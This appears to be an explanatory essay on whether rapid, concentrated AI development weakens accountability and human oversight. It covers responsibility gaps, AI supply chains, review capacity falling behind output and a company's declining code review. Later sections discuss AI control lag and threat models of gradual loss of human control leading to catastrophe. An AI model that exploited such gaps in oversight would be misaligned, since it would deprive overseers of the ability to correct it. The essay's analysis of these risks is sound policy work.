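# How rapid, concentrated AI development affects accountability and human oversight

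## What accountability and human oversight require

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means that someone has to answer for an AI system's actions to others who can question the answer and act on it. Human oversight is the ability of a person or institution to understand, question, stop or reverse what the system does. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and to William I of England, who in 1085 required all property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead.

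Government offices, hospitals and companies increasingly make decisions with the help of AI models that they did not build. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that a few well-resourced organisations dominate the development of the most advanced models. Those organisations also release new versions in quick succession. Both the speed and the concentration could make it harder to find out who is responsible for a decision, to question it and to get it corrected. Whether they do depends on what accountability consists of, which ordinary political usage does little to clarify because it applies the word to almost any virtue an organisation might have.

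### An actor, a forum and five conditions

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complains that accountability has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He deliberately defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a ruined reputation. They must be possible, even if the forum never imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

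Five practical conditions follow, four from the definition and one from outside it.

1. An identifiable actor. A forum cannot question "the system". It needs a person or an organisation with a name.
2. Information. The forum has to learn what the actor did and on what grounds.
3. Time and competence to judge. A right to ask questions is worth little to a forum that cannot follow the answers, or that gets them after the decision has taken effect.
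4. Power to impose consequences. The forum may borrow this power. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can expose a failure to a parliament that can.
5. A remedy for the person harmed.

The last condition goes beyond Bovens's definition. A minister could satisfy that definition by explaining himself, facing hostile questions and resigning, even if the family whose benefit his department wrongly stopped received nothing. Hopkins and colleagues divide remedies into recourse, which halts the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which keeps it from happening.

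Bovens had public bodies in mind, but most AI developers are private companies, so the source of their duty to explain matters more. He calls accountability "vertical" when the forum has formal power over the actor and "horizontal" when the actor gives its account more or less voluntarily. A safety report that a company chooses to publish is a horizontal account. Bovens leaves open whether such arrangements amount to full accountability, because the audience often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction.

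### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Accountability is easy to confuse with responsibility, liability and transparency. Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, defines responsibility as contributing to an outcome and accountability as having to answer or suffer sanctions for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate liability with responsibility, and that a discussion confined to who must pay for harm overlooks much else. Transparency is openness about what one does. Bovens counts it as only a precondition of accountability, since publishing a document does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

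Accountability is different from responsibility, liability and transparency. Suppose a hospital's booking software deletes a patient's appointment and the patient's illness gets worse. The programmer who wrote the faulty line is responsible, but he left years ago and nobody will ever ask him about it. An insurer that did not contribute to the error pays the patient under a no-fault scheme, so it has liability without having to explain anything. A volunteer who had no part in the software provides transparency by posting its full code online, where nobody is obliged to read it. Only the new chief executive is being held to account. She was appointed after the error and owes the patient no money, but she has to explain the error in closed session to a board that can dismiss her.

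### Oversight before, during and after use

Oversight overlaps with accountability but covers more. Bovens points out that orders, laws and financial incentives all steer conduct, but none of them by itself makes anyone explain that conduct to a forum. For AI systems, a useful way to distinguish oversight from accountability is by when each takes place.

Approval before use means that someone with authority examines a system and can refuse to let it run. This can prevent harm, but the approver judges one version of the system and has to predict how it will behave. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described how that prediction fails for machines that keep learning in use. The software that controls a bank of lifts in an office tower has to keep adapting to the building's traffic, so a few months after installation it differs somewhat from the version the inspector saw.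 A model that does not learn in use raises the same problem once its developer updates it. Hopkins and colleagues describe updates to an underlying model that introduce new errors into a finished product without the knowledge of the organisation using the product.

In supervision during use, a person monitors the running system and has the power to intervene. Whether this works often depends on the third condition, time and competence. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes how operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with too little training and displays that were confusing and often wrong. Matthias adds an economic obstacle, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check every result, nobody would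 need the program.

Review after the event establishes what went wrong and who should put it right. It comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, which looks back at conduct. The chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that a forum may monitor an actor while it acts, but still places accountability basically after the fact. Review comes too late to protect the first victim, though it has some effect in advance because officials who expect questions tend to adjust their policies. It also depends on somebody having kept records.

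### Many hands, and machines that take the blame

The first condition, an identifiable actor, is already hard to meet inside a single organisation. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. In Bovens's account, committees draft a policy, members leave before it takes effect, and newcomers follow habits they did not start, resulting in "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

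A forum can deal with this in several ways. It can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, without establishing which employee did what. It can also make the person at the top answer for everyone, blame every member equally, or judge each member by their own contribution. Thompson favours holding individuals responsible. If only the organisation is responsible, he argues, then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. He also thinks that investigators give up too early. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but investigators may still be able to identify who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Where the harm still exceeds what any individual did, he proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's design, so that the forum knows whom to ask if harm occurs again. He concedes the irony that this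 adds to the number of people among whom responsibility is divided.

Computers add further obstacles to accountability. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, later revisited. The first is the problem of many hands. The second is the "bug", when developers excuse an error by saying that all software has errors. The third is the computer as scapegoat, when people blame the machine as though it were a moral agent. The fourth is ownership without liability, when a company keeps the rights to its software but disclaims responsibility for what it does.

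In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes an organisational version of the scapegoat, which he calls an accountability sink. This is an arrangement in which a rule or procedure is blamed for a decision, so the complaint never reaches anyone who could change it. For example, a clerk must follow a rule written by people who never meet the customer. Accountability sinks can exist without computers, though a computer can serve as an effective one.

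### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be no responsible person to find, whereas the barriers described so far only make it hard to identify someone who is responsible.

Matthias argued that we can justly hold someone responsible only if that person knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With ordinary devices, the manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual. The owner is therefore responsible if a properly used candle burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. If it also learns by trial and error while in service, mistakes are part of how it works. When an adaptive lift strands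 an executive on the 34th floor and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer could not have predicted it and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

He allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the danger, which leaves some room for a reply. Nobody controls each output, but people decided to build the machine, sell it and use it in an occupied building.

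Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes the reply further and argues that many people are responsible where Matthias found no one. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an answer, and we would think him callous if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener generalises that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He then imagines a self-driving car whose software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and whose owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software error nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The engineer and the owner must both answer for it, as must everyone else who contributed to it and had such an obligation.

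Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this as genuine moral responsibility, and he calls his argument an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. His account is also weak in practice, because a blameless person may fulfil the duty just by saying "I did my best, but I failed", which gives a grieving family some acknowledgement but is of almost no use to a regulator. Still, he shows that a duty to answer does not require control over every result. So even if Matthias's gap remains as a gap in blame, a legislature or contracting authority can assign the duty to answer beforehand to a person or an institution, as Thompson proposes for governments. It can nearly always find one, and the exceptions are likely to be cases where the company has dissolved or is in a country whose courts will not help.

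### From the chip maker to the claimant

The many hands behind an AI system belong to many organisations. Hopkins and colleagues map their roles in what they call an AI supply chain. Infrastructure companies make the chips, run the data centres and rent out computing power. Others supply data. A provider trains the model on that data and sells access to it. Intermediaries adapt the model or build tools around it. A deployer uses the result in its own decisions or products. The chain ends with the person affected, who may not know that AI was involved. One company can fill several of these roles.

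In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a disability benefit. The benefits agency summarises medical letters with a tool it bought from a software firm, which built the tool on a large provider's model. The summary of her specialist's letter omits the sentence saying that she cannot stand for more than ten minutes. A caseworker reads the summary and refuses the claim. The omission resulted from the combination of the software firm's instruction to keep summaries short, the agency's instruction to list only "confirmed" limitations, and a model update the month before, none of which would have caused it alone.

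| Link | Explain the refusal? | Stop the tool? | Repair the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Only the rule applied and the summary | For this claim, if agency rules allow | Can ask for the claim to be reopened |
| Agency (deployer) | The legal grounds, but not the missing sentence | Yes, for all claims | Yes: reverse it, correct the file, pay arrears |
| Software firm | Its own instructions and logs | Yes, for its customers | No, though it can change the tool |
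| Provider | How the updated model behaves in tests | Yes, by withdrawing the update | No, though it can correct the model |
| Cloud company | No | Yes, by cutting off the service for everyone on it | No |
| Chip maker | No | No, once it has sold the chips | No |

Only the agency can give the woman her money. It can do so without understanding the fault, by having someone read the original letter. But it cannot explain the omission alone, and until somebody does, the next claimant is exposed to the same error.

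The explanation is split among the organisations in the supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limited distance that each participant can see along the chain. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example in which each organisation can add standing instructions to a language model but can see only its own. In the woman's case, the firm and the agency each wrote a defensible instruction without seeing the other's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers probably keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when components interact, so no supplier knew of them. Even mapping the chain for a real office would take some work, because researchers have documented relatively little about who supplies whom,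 according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

Lawmakers tend to assume that one organisation in the chain has enough control to be the target of a rule. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, credits Cobbe and colleagues with overturning that assumption. Even if no organisation has that much control, lawmakers can still assign responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to keep the deployer's responsibility intact and add duties for the others, in proportion to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The woman would then complain to the agency, which owes her a decision and a reason. The agency would need the right to demand answers from the software firm and the provider, and it would have needed enough bargaining power to get that right into the contract.

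## The argument that fast, concentrated development weakens accountability

To correct the disability claim and prevent another error, the benefits agency needed time to check its tool and enough bargaining power to make its suppliers answer questions. Critics of the AI industry argue that fast, concentrated development leaves such organisations with less of both. These critics include a pope, a policy institute in New York and a co-founder of an AI company. Most of them make only part of the argument, which has six premises in full.

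1. Accountability needs an identifiable actor, information, time and competence to judge, power to impose consequences, and a remedy for the person harmed.
2. When developers release and change models quickly, a forum has less time to judge each one.
3. When a few companies supply what everyone else needs, their customers, and even governments, come to depend on them. Imposing consequences on a company then costs the forum more.
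4. Company secrecy and the complexity of the models keep information from the forum.
5. Institutions that make many decisions in haste steer by metrics, numbers that stand in for what matters, instead of by judgement. Adding a human reviewer does not restore the lost judgement.
6. Nothing else about fast, concentrated development makes up for these losses.

The conclusion is that accountability is weaker than it would be if development were slower or spread over more developers.

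The conclusion depends on the sixth premise, which is easy to overlook. Premises 2 to 5 each describe a loss, but there could still be gains elsewhere. None of the four concerns whether there is an identifiable actor, and concentration may even help with that, because a regulator looking for the maker of a faulty model has only a handful of companies to consider.

### Why a list of harms cannot settle it

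The argument is that accountability is weaker when AI development is fast and concentrated than when it is slower or spread across more developers. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 500 claims using a tool built on a dominant provider's model. These errors support the argument only if more of those 500 people would have got an answer and a correction had the agency used a model that changed once in five years, or one of twenty competing models.

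A fair comparison would look at how often someone notices an error, how long correction takes, whether anyone faces consequences and whether the victim gets a remedy, rather than at the number of errors. A better model could halve the number of wrong refusals and still leave each refused claimant with nobody to complain to, so harm and accountability would both fall. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, similarly points out that concentration can affect people's rights even when a particular AI output is accurate.

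Much of the evidence that critics cite does not compare concentrated AI development with less concentrated development. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) draw on more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice, and conclude that the people affected could seldom contest them. They add that the failures were similar even though the techniques and vendors varied. This is a serious criticism of automated decision-making, but it fits poorly with the argument that concentration is to blame. If many vendors' products failed in similar ways, the number of vendors may matter less than how banks, employers and courts used the products.

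A comparison also doesn't show whether accountability is good enough, because accountability can weaken and remain adequate, or improve and remain poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about the "capability–control gap", G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and C_control is society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure either term.

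### Who makes the argument

Leo XIV (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) published that May. He defines accountability as people being able to identify who must answer for a decision and justify it, who monitors it, and who can challenge it and repair the harm it causes. Unlike Bovens, he includes remedy in the definition, but he does not mention sanctions there.

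He writes that technology often grows faster than the norms, safeguards and institutions that could govern it. Asking for slower adoption is therefore, in his view, a form of responsible care and not opposition to progress. He wants a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

Leo XIV starts his discussion of concentration with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local communities can do for themselves. Earlier popes used it to set limits on the state. Leo argues that in digital life the highest level is now the large technology companies, which monopolise expertise, data and the authority to decide. He therefore asks for independent checks on them, openness about their algorithms and ways to seek recourse. When a few hold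 such power, he writes, it tends to become opaque and evade public oversight, and it leads to new forms of dependence.

He also finds the models themselves opaque, because developers "cultivate" a model more than they build it, so even they have only a limited understanding of how it works. On metrics, he adopts his predecessor Francis's idea of a "technocratic paradigm", the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. He adds that every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. If an algorithm in effect decides who deserves a job or a loan and nobody takes responsibility for that judgement, the algorithm's apparent neutrality makes a refusal hard to dispute.

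But Leo XIV does not hold the sixth premise. He calls for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does its job, and there would be little point in asking for these if nothing could make up for the losses. He warns that without such safeguards, whoever controls the data, infrastructure and computing power will shape the rules. He also asks for more than accountability. He argues that communities should help set the standards, not just check compliance with them, so a company that explained itself fully and accepted every penalty would still not satisfy him if it alone chose which moral values to build into its models. He offers moral teaching and does not test his claims about speed and concentration against cases, so other evidence is needed to establish whether they are true.

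The critics of corporate power explain the mechanism in more detail. *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, a December 2023 opinion article in MIT Technology Review by Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that the dominant companies release systems before they are ready in order to stay dominant. Kak and Myers West lead the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. They argue that nearly every start-up and research lab depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Their example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, supported him and promised to hire staff who wanted to leave, and Altman returned. On this reading, the board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but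 could not make the dismissal last.

Brennan and colleagues, writing for the same institute, argue that it is better to ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society than whether its chatbot is useful. They emphasise the people affected by AI systems, who often cannot opt out or seek a remedy when a system makes a mistake. They also argue that these systems concentrate power among deployers, such as employers and government agencies. This differs from the concentration among providers in premise 3, because an agency can hold great power over a claimant while having almost none over the company that supplies its model.

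Marciniak, of the University of Gdańsk, examines human rights in the European Union and makes a narrower claim. He argues that market power becomes "private governance" when a company's contract terms and technical choices settle matters that the people affected cannot negotiate. He sees the greatest risk to rights when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. He says that concentration does not in itself violate rights. He also thinks that counting products is not enough to measure concentration, since several competing models may all run on one company's cloud. His argument is based on dependence, and the speed of releases plays almost no part in it.

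In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato makes a political version of the argument, that market power can turn into the power to set rules. He thinks dominant platforms and populist politicians both tend to regard regulators and courts as obstacles to speed and scale, though for different reasons. If he is right, the bodies that oversee companies may be weak partly because those companies helped to weaken them. Fortunato adds that none of this is inevitable and that much depends on how governments manage the transition.

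Other writers worry about what happens inside AI companies as AI takes over AI development. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, reports on a workshop on this subject and endorses its main conclusions. He is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, so the concern also exists within the industry. The participants expected human oversight of research to decline as AI did more of the research. Faster progress would also make it harder for researchers, executives, policymakers and the public to notice a dangerous development, understand it and intervene. The two effects reinforce each other, because human work adds less to the research as it speeds up.

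A company that replaced its staff with AI would also lose an informal check on its leaders. An engineer who is asked to build something improper can object, refuse or tell a journalist, and a leader who needs only a dozen engineers has fewer people to persuade than one who needs hundreds. Commercial pressure could lead companies to cut staff even if no one meant to escape scrutiny, since a company that kept employees to provide that scrutiny would pay wages that its rivals avoided. Accountability could instead improve if companies used cheap AI labour to audit their own work or moved more people into supervision.

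### Four combinations of speed and concentration

The argument makes one claim about speed and another about concentration, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for both. Development can be fast or slow, and concentrated or dispersed, which gives four combinations. The table shows what premises 2 and 3 predict about time and power for each combination, along with the expected failure.

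| Development | Time to judge | Power to impose consequences | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and concentrated | Short | Weak | An error reaches many users before anyone has reviewed it, and few of them can leave |
| Fast and dispersed | Short | Stronger | Users can leave, but regulators lose track of who made what |
| Slow and concentrated | Long | Weak | People find the error, but those in charge refuse to act on it |
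| Slow and dispersed | Long | Stronger | Errors stay local, and nobody with authority looks for them |

Cases of slow, concentrated development are the best test of the claim that speed weakens accountability. The British Post Office relied for years on one supplier's accounting system, Horizon, and prosecuted branch managers based on its faulty figures. Accountability can therefore fail gravely without rapid development, though speed might still make such failures more frequent.

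Assessing the claim about concentration requires comparing fast, concentrated development with fast, dispersed development, where the prediction is less certain. Dispersal gives customers more bargaining power because they can switch to another company. It also gives the regulator more companies to examine in the same short time, and if anyone can copy and modify a model, it may be hard to find the person responsible. Dispersal therefore improves one of the five conditions and may worsen two others, and it is unclear from the premises which effect is larger.

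Speed and concentration together may also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a provider changes its model every six weeks and the benefits agency needs sixteen weeks to test a version. By the time the agency has finished, two newer versions have come out. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for situations where important changes come faster than people can assess and respond to them. They point out that safeguards can still hold despite the lag, because existing restrictions may already cover the change or the deployer may postpone it. But to postpone it, the agency must keep the tested version running, which usually requires the provider's cooperation. An agency that could switch to any of three other suppliers has a fair chance of getting that cooperation, while one that cannot switch has to take the update on the provider's terms. If the harm arises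 this way, speed should do much more damage where customers depend on one provider than where they are free to switch.

It may be hard to change the speed of AI development without also changing how concentrated it is. Marciniak describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation. A few companies may be able to move fast because they are large. Splitting them up could therefore slow development, or it could create more rivals and intensify the race. Strict approval rules might slow development but drive out small developers who cannot afford to comply. Leo XIV wants both a slower pace and an end to monopoly control, but a policy that achieves one may make the other harder to achieve.

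### What would refute each premise

The first premise is partly a definition, so evidence alone cannot refute it. A critic could object that only correction matters to the victim, and that an error can sometimes be corrected without meeting the other conditions. For instance, the benefits agency could pay the woman what it owes her without anyone having to answer for the error.

The premise about speed would be false if reviewers kept pace, either because testing sped up along with releases or because deployers routinely held back new versions until they had checked them. Confirming the premise would require knowing how long a competent review takes and what reviewers missed, as well as the release dates.

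Dependence would matter less than premise 3 implies if customers could switch providers easily, or if regulators regularly penalised the largest companies and changed their conduct. There is some evidence of effective enforcement. Brennan and colleagues report that the US Department of Justice proved in court that Google maintained illegal monopolies in search and advertising, which shows that dependence does not remove the power to impose consequences. Brennan and colleagues also note that the proceedings revealed how much AI start-ups rely on the large companies' infrastructure, which suggests that a court can rule against a company without ending others' dependence on it.

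The complexity of neural networks does not by itself show that concentrated development makes opacity worse, because a network trained slowly by a small university is also hard to interpret. The premise about opacity needs evidence that speed or concentration adds to the difficulty. Marciniak suggests one possible link, that researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge a large company's claims about its most advanced models. Evidence against the premise would show that independent researchers, courts and regulators get the information they need from the largest developers, and at least as readily as from small ones.

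Premise 5 makes two claims, and either could be false. Bureaucracies had targets before they had AI, and institutions might use AI at great scale without relying on metrics more than they did before. Or human reviewers might catch and reverse enough errors to restore the judgement that the metric displaced, though the presence of a reviewer would not show that this happens. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the permission and the ability to change the result.

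The sixth premise, that no compensating advantage exists, is the hardest to establish because a single large advantage would refute it. For example, a few prominent companies might be easier to inspect, sue and regulate than hundreds of obscure ones. A defender could make the weaker claim that the advantages exist but are smaller than the losses, which is more reasonable but requires weighing the two.

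### From weak accountability to catastrophe

Some people who worry about accountability also worry that AI could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Such a catastrophe might come from an error that nobody can correct in time, and weak accountability makes errors harder to correct. The inference from weak accountability to catastrophe is reasonable but limited. Sienicki and Sienicki write that "concentration alone does not establish catastrophe", and that anyone who argues that one could lead to the other must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They also don't consider wide diffusion automatically safe, since it may make powerful capabilities harder to monitor and govern.

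They break the path to disaster into stages. A hazardous process has to begin, have serious effects and spread widely, and then people have to fail to stop it. Even a civilisation-wide disaster need not be permanent, because survivors may recover. Each stage needs its own evidence. The argument about accountability mainly concerns the failure to stop the process, and to some extent recovery. It gives no reason to think that a sufficiently dangerous error will occur.

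How much weak accountability adds to the risk depends on how likely a dangerous error is in the first place. Suppose, for illustration, that an error has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, and weak accountability raises the chance that nobody stops it from 10 to 20 per cent. The risk of an unstopped error then doubles, from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. If the error has only a one in a million chance of occurring, the risk still doubles, but only to one in five million. The argument supports the relative increase but doesn't establish how likely the error is to occur.

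Review comes after the event, so it is of little use against irreversible harm, and a disaster could destroy the very institutions that would hold an inquiry. Review is more useful for the small failures that come first. If a forum investigates a minor malfunction properly, the developer may fix the fault before it appears in a more powerful system, but when releases come too quickly for anyone to investigate, the same fault can pass from one version to the next.

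Concentration can make an error spread further. When hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same model, one weakness can cause all of them to fail under similar conditions, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Writing in MIT Technology Review, Kak, Myers West and Whittaker warn of such single points of failure and cite Gary Gensler, then the chief US securities regulator, who feared that dependence on a few models could spread a single failure through the financial system. A shared provider can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, if it recognises the fault and is willing to act.

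Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route to catastrophe that bears more directly on accountability. People hand more and more important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to direct events, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. This permanent loss of human influence is itself the catastrophe, and it need not begin with a disaster. But delegating decisions is not enough to cause it, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the option of replacing them, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The argument would have to show that all of these disappear permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that a company is hard to sue or a model is hard to inspect.

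People can accept the argument about accountability without believing that AI threatens to cause human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, distinguishes real concerns about AI safety from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She points instead to the field of risk assessment, which already has rigorous standards and methods.

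## How fast development outruns review

The premise that speed weakens accountability covers three speeds: how quickly AI becomes more capable, how quickly companies release new models, and how quickly institutions adopt them.

Researchers often measure a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, estimates that this length doubles about every four months, down from an earlier rate of every seven months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. This pace is mainly a problem for legislators, because they base laws on what AI can do at the time of drafting.

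Releases matter more to the people who have to test each version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company while Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The benefits agency's tests take sixteen weeks, so it would have fallen behind at that pace.

Adoption was slower. In June 2025 the software company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within twelve months. Reaching it took ten months, even though the company paid for as much AI as its staff wanted to use. The pace of adoption determines how many people an error can reach, and how long an institution has to change its procedures before the error reaches them.

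### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose the benefits agency first tries its summarising tool on fifty claims. It could drop the tool in an afternoon, but they may not include a claim where the tool leaves out a vital sentence. Three years later, the agency knows about the problem because tribunals have overturned hundreds of refusals over such omissions. By then it has dismissed the staff who used to read medical letters in full, and the finance ministry has cut its budget to match, so it can no longer afford to stop using the tool.

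Rapid adoption worsens the dilemma because it leaves less time when the harm is visible and adoption is still easy to reverse. Rapid releases have a more mixed effect. The agency depends on the tool because it has lost its staff, not because new versions come out quickly, and a provider that updates its model often can at least correct a known fault soon.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why his company at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell how, or how to test for it. It feared that an early law would impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks, and it expected disclosure rules to produce the evidence for a better law. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough to require outside testing and to let the government block a model's release.

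This strategy depends on legislators acting soon after the evidence arrives. Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind. An AI developer also benefits while regulation is light, which is a reason to treat its account of why it waited with some caution.

### When output grows and review does not

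An organisation that makes 400 changes to its software each month may have enough reviewers to check them all. If its output then doubles every four months while the reviewers' capacity stays the same, review will fall behind.

| Months elapsed | Changes per month | Changes checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | All |
| 4 | 800 | 400 | One half |
| 8 | 1,600 | 400 | One quarter |
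| 12 | 3,200 | 400 | One eighth |

After t months, the reviewers check a share of 2^(−t/4) of the changes. If the organisation doubled its reviewing staff over the year, the reviewers would still check only a quarter of the changes at the end of it. A tool that made each of the original reviewers four times as fast would let them check every change until the eighth month, after which the share would fall.

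The example may assume too high a rate of growth. The length of task a model can complete may double every four months without output doubling, since a model that can do a twelve-hour job does not necessarily produce more changes for people to read. Code per engineer at Anthropic did rise eightfold, but over roughly a year and a half, which is a doubling about every six months.

Reviewers could also keep up by checking the riskiest changes first. If 90 per cent of serious faults were in the riskiest eighth of changes, and reviewers could identify that eighth, they could catch most of the serious faults by checking only those changes. But some dangerous changes look harmless. The instruction to keep medical summaries short, which contributed to a claimant losing her benefit, would probably have seemed low-risk to any reviewer.

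Better output also helps, but less than the drop in the fault rate suggests. Suppose that 8 per cent of changes contain a fault at the start and only 1 per cent do a year later. Because the organisation is by then making eight times as many changes, it still produces 32 faulty ones a month. At the start, its reviewers saw all 32. A year later, if they choose changes at random, they see about four, and the other 28 are released without review.

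The organisation could instead release only what someone has checked. Changes would then queue, and output would slow to the speed of review. Drug regulation works this way. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and he expects AI to overload that system with new candidates. Patients would suffer from the delay, but the drugs would not go on sale unexamined. Fast development therefore produces a backlog, and it also weakens review if the organisation is allowed to clear that backlog by checking less.

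### A software company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied was free to do so. It sells customer-support software and buys its AI coding tools from others. Its developers submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues can examine before it joins the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

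Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Human review would have fallen further, to about 43 per cent, if each reviewer had handled only as many pull requests as before. Reviewers kept the figure up mostly by approving more changes without comment. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, close to the 19 per cent expected if each reviewer had commented on only as many as before. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but each person's capacity for detailed review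 seems to have been almost fixed, much as in the example.

The company's record of faults is less alarming. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, though it should have risen if the missing reviews had been catching many serious errors. A rougher check found no surge of bug fixes in the two weeks after developers merged AI-written code. AI-written changes were also no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. Many of the lost reviews may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have replaced them adequately.

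He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They do not rule out a slower one, because reversals miss many defects, including any that nobody has noticed, and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. When a fault appears in a change that no reviewer read, the forum investigating it has fewer people to ask.

Reviewers are also commenting less on code in public AI projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source code from 224 organisations. Among changes without detectable AI use, the share that got a human review stayed near 80 per cent between early 2024 and mid-2026, but the number of review comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. For changes with detectable AI use, the comment rate fell to 36 per cent of its 2024 level. These figures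 suggest reduced attention but don't prove it, because longer or plainer code might need fewer comments per line.

### Oversight inside an AI developer

Anthropic has handed more work to AI than the software company has. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. But line counts are a fairly good measure of the burden on reviewers, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

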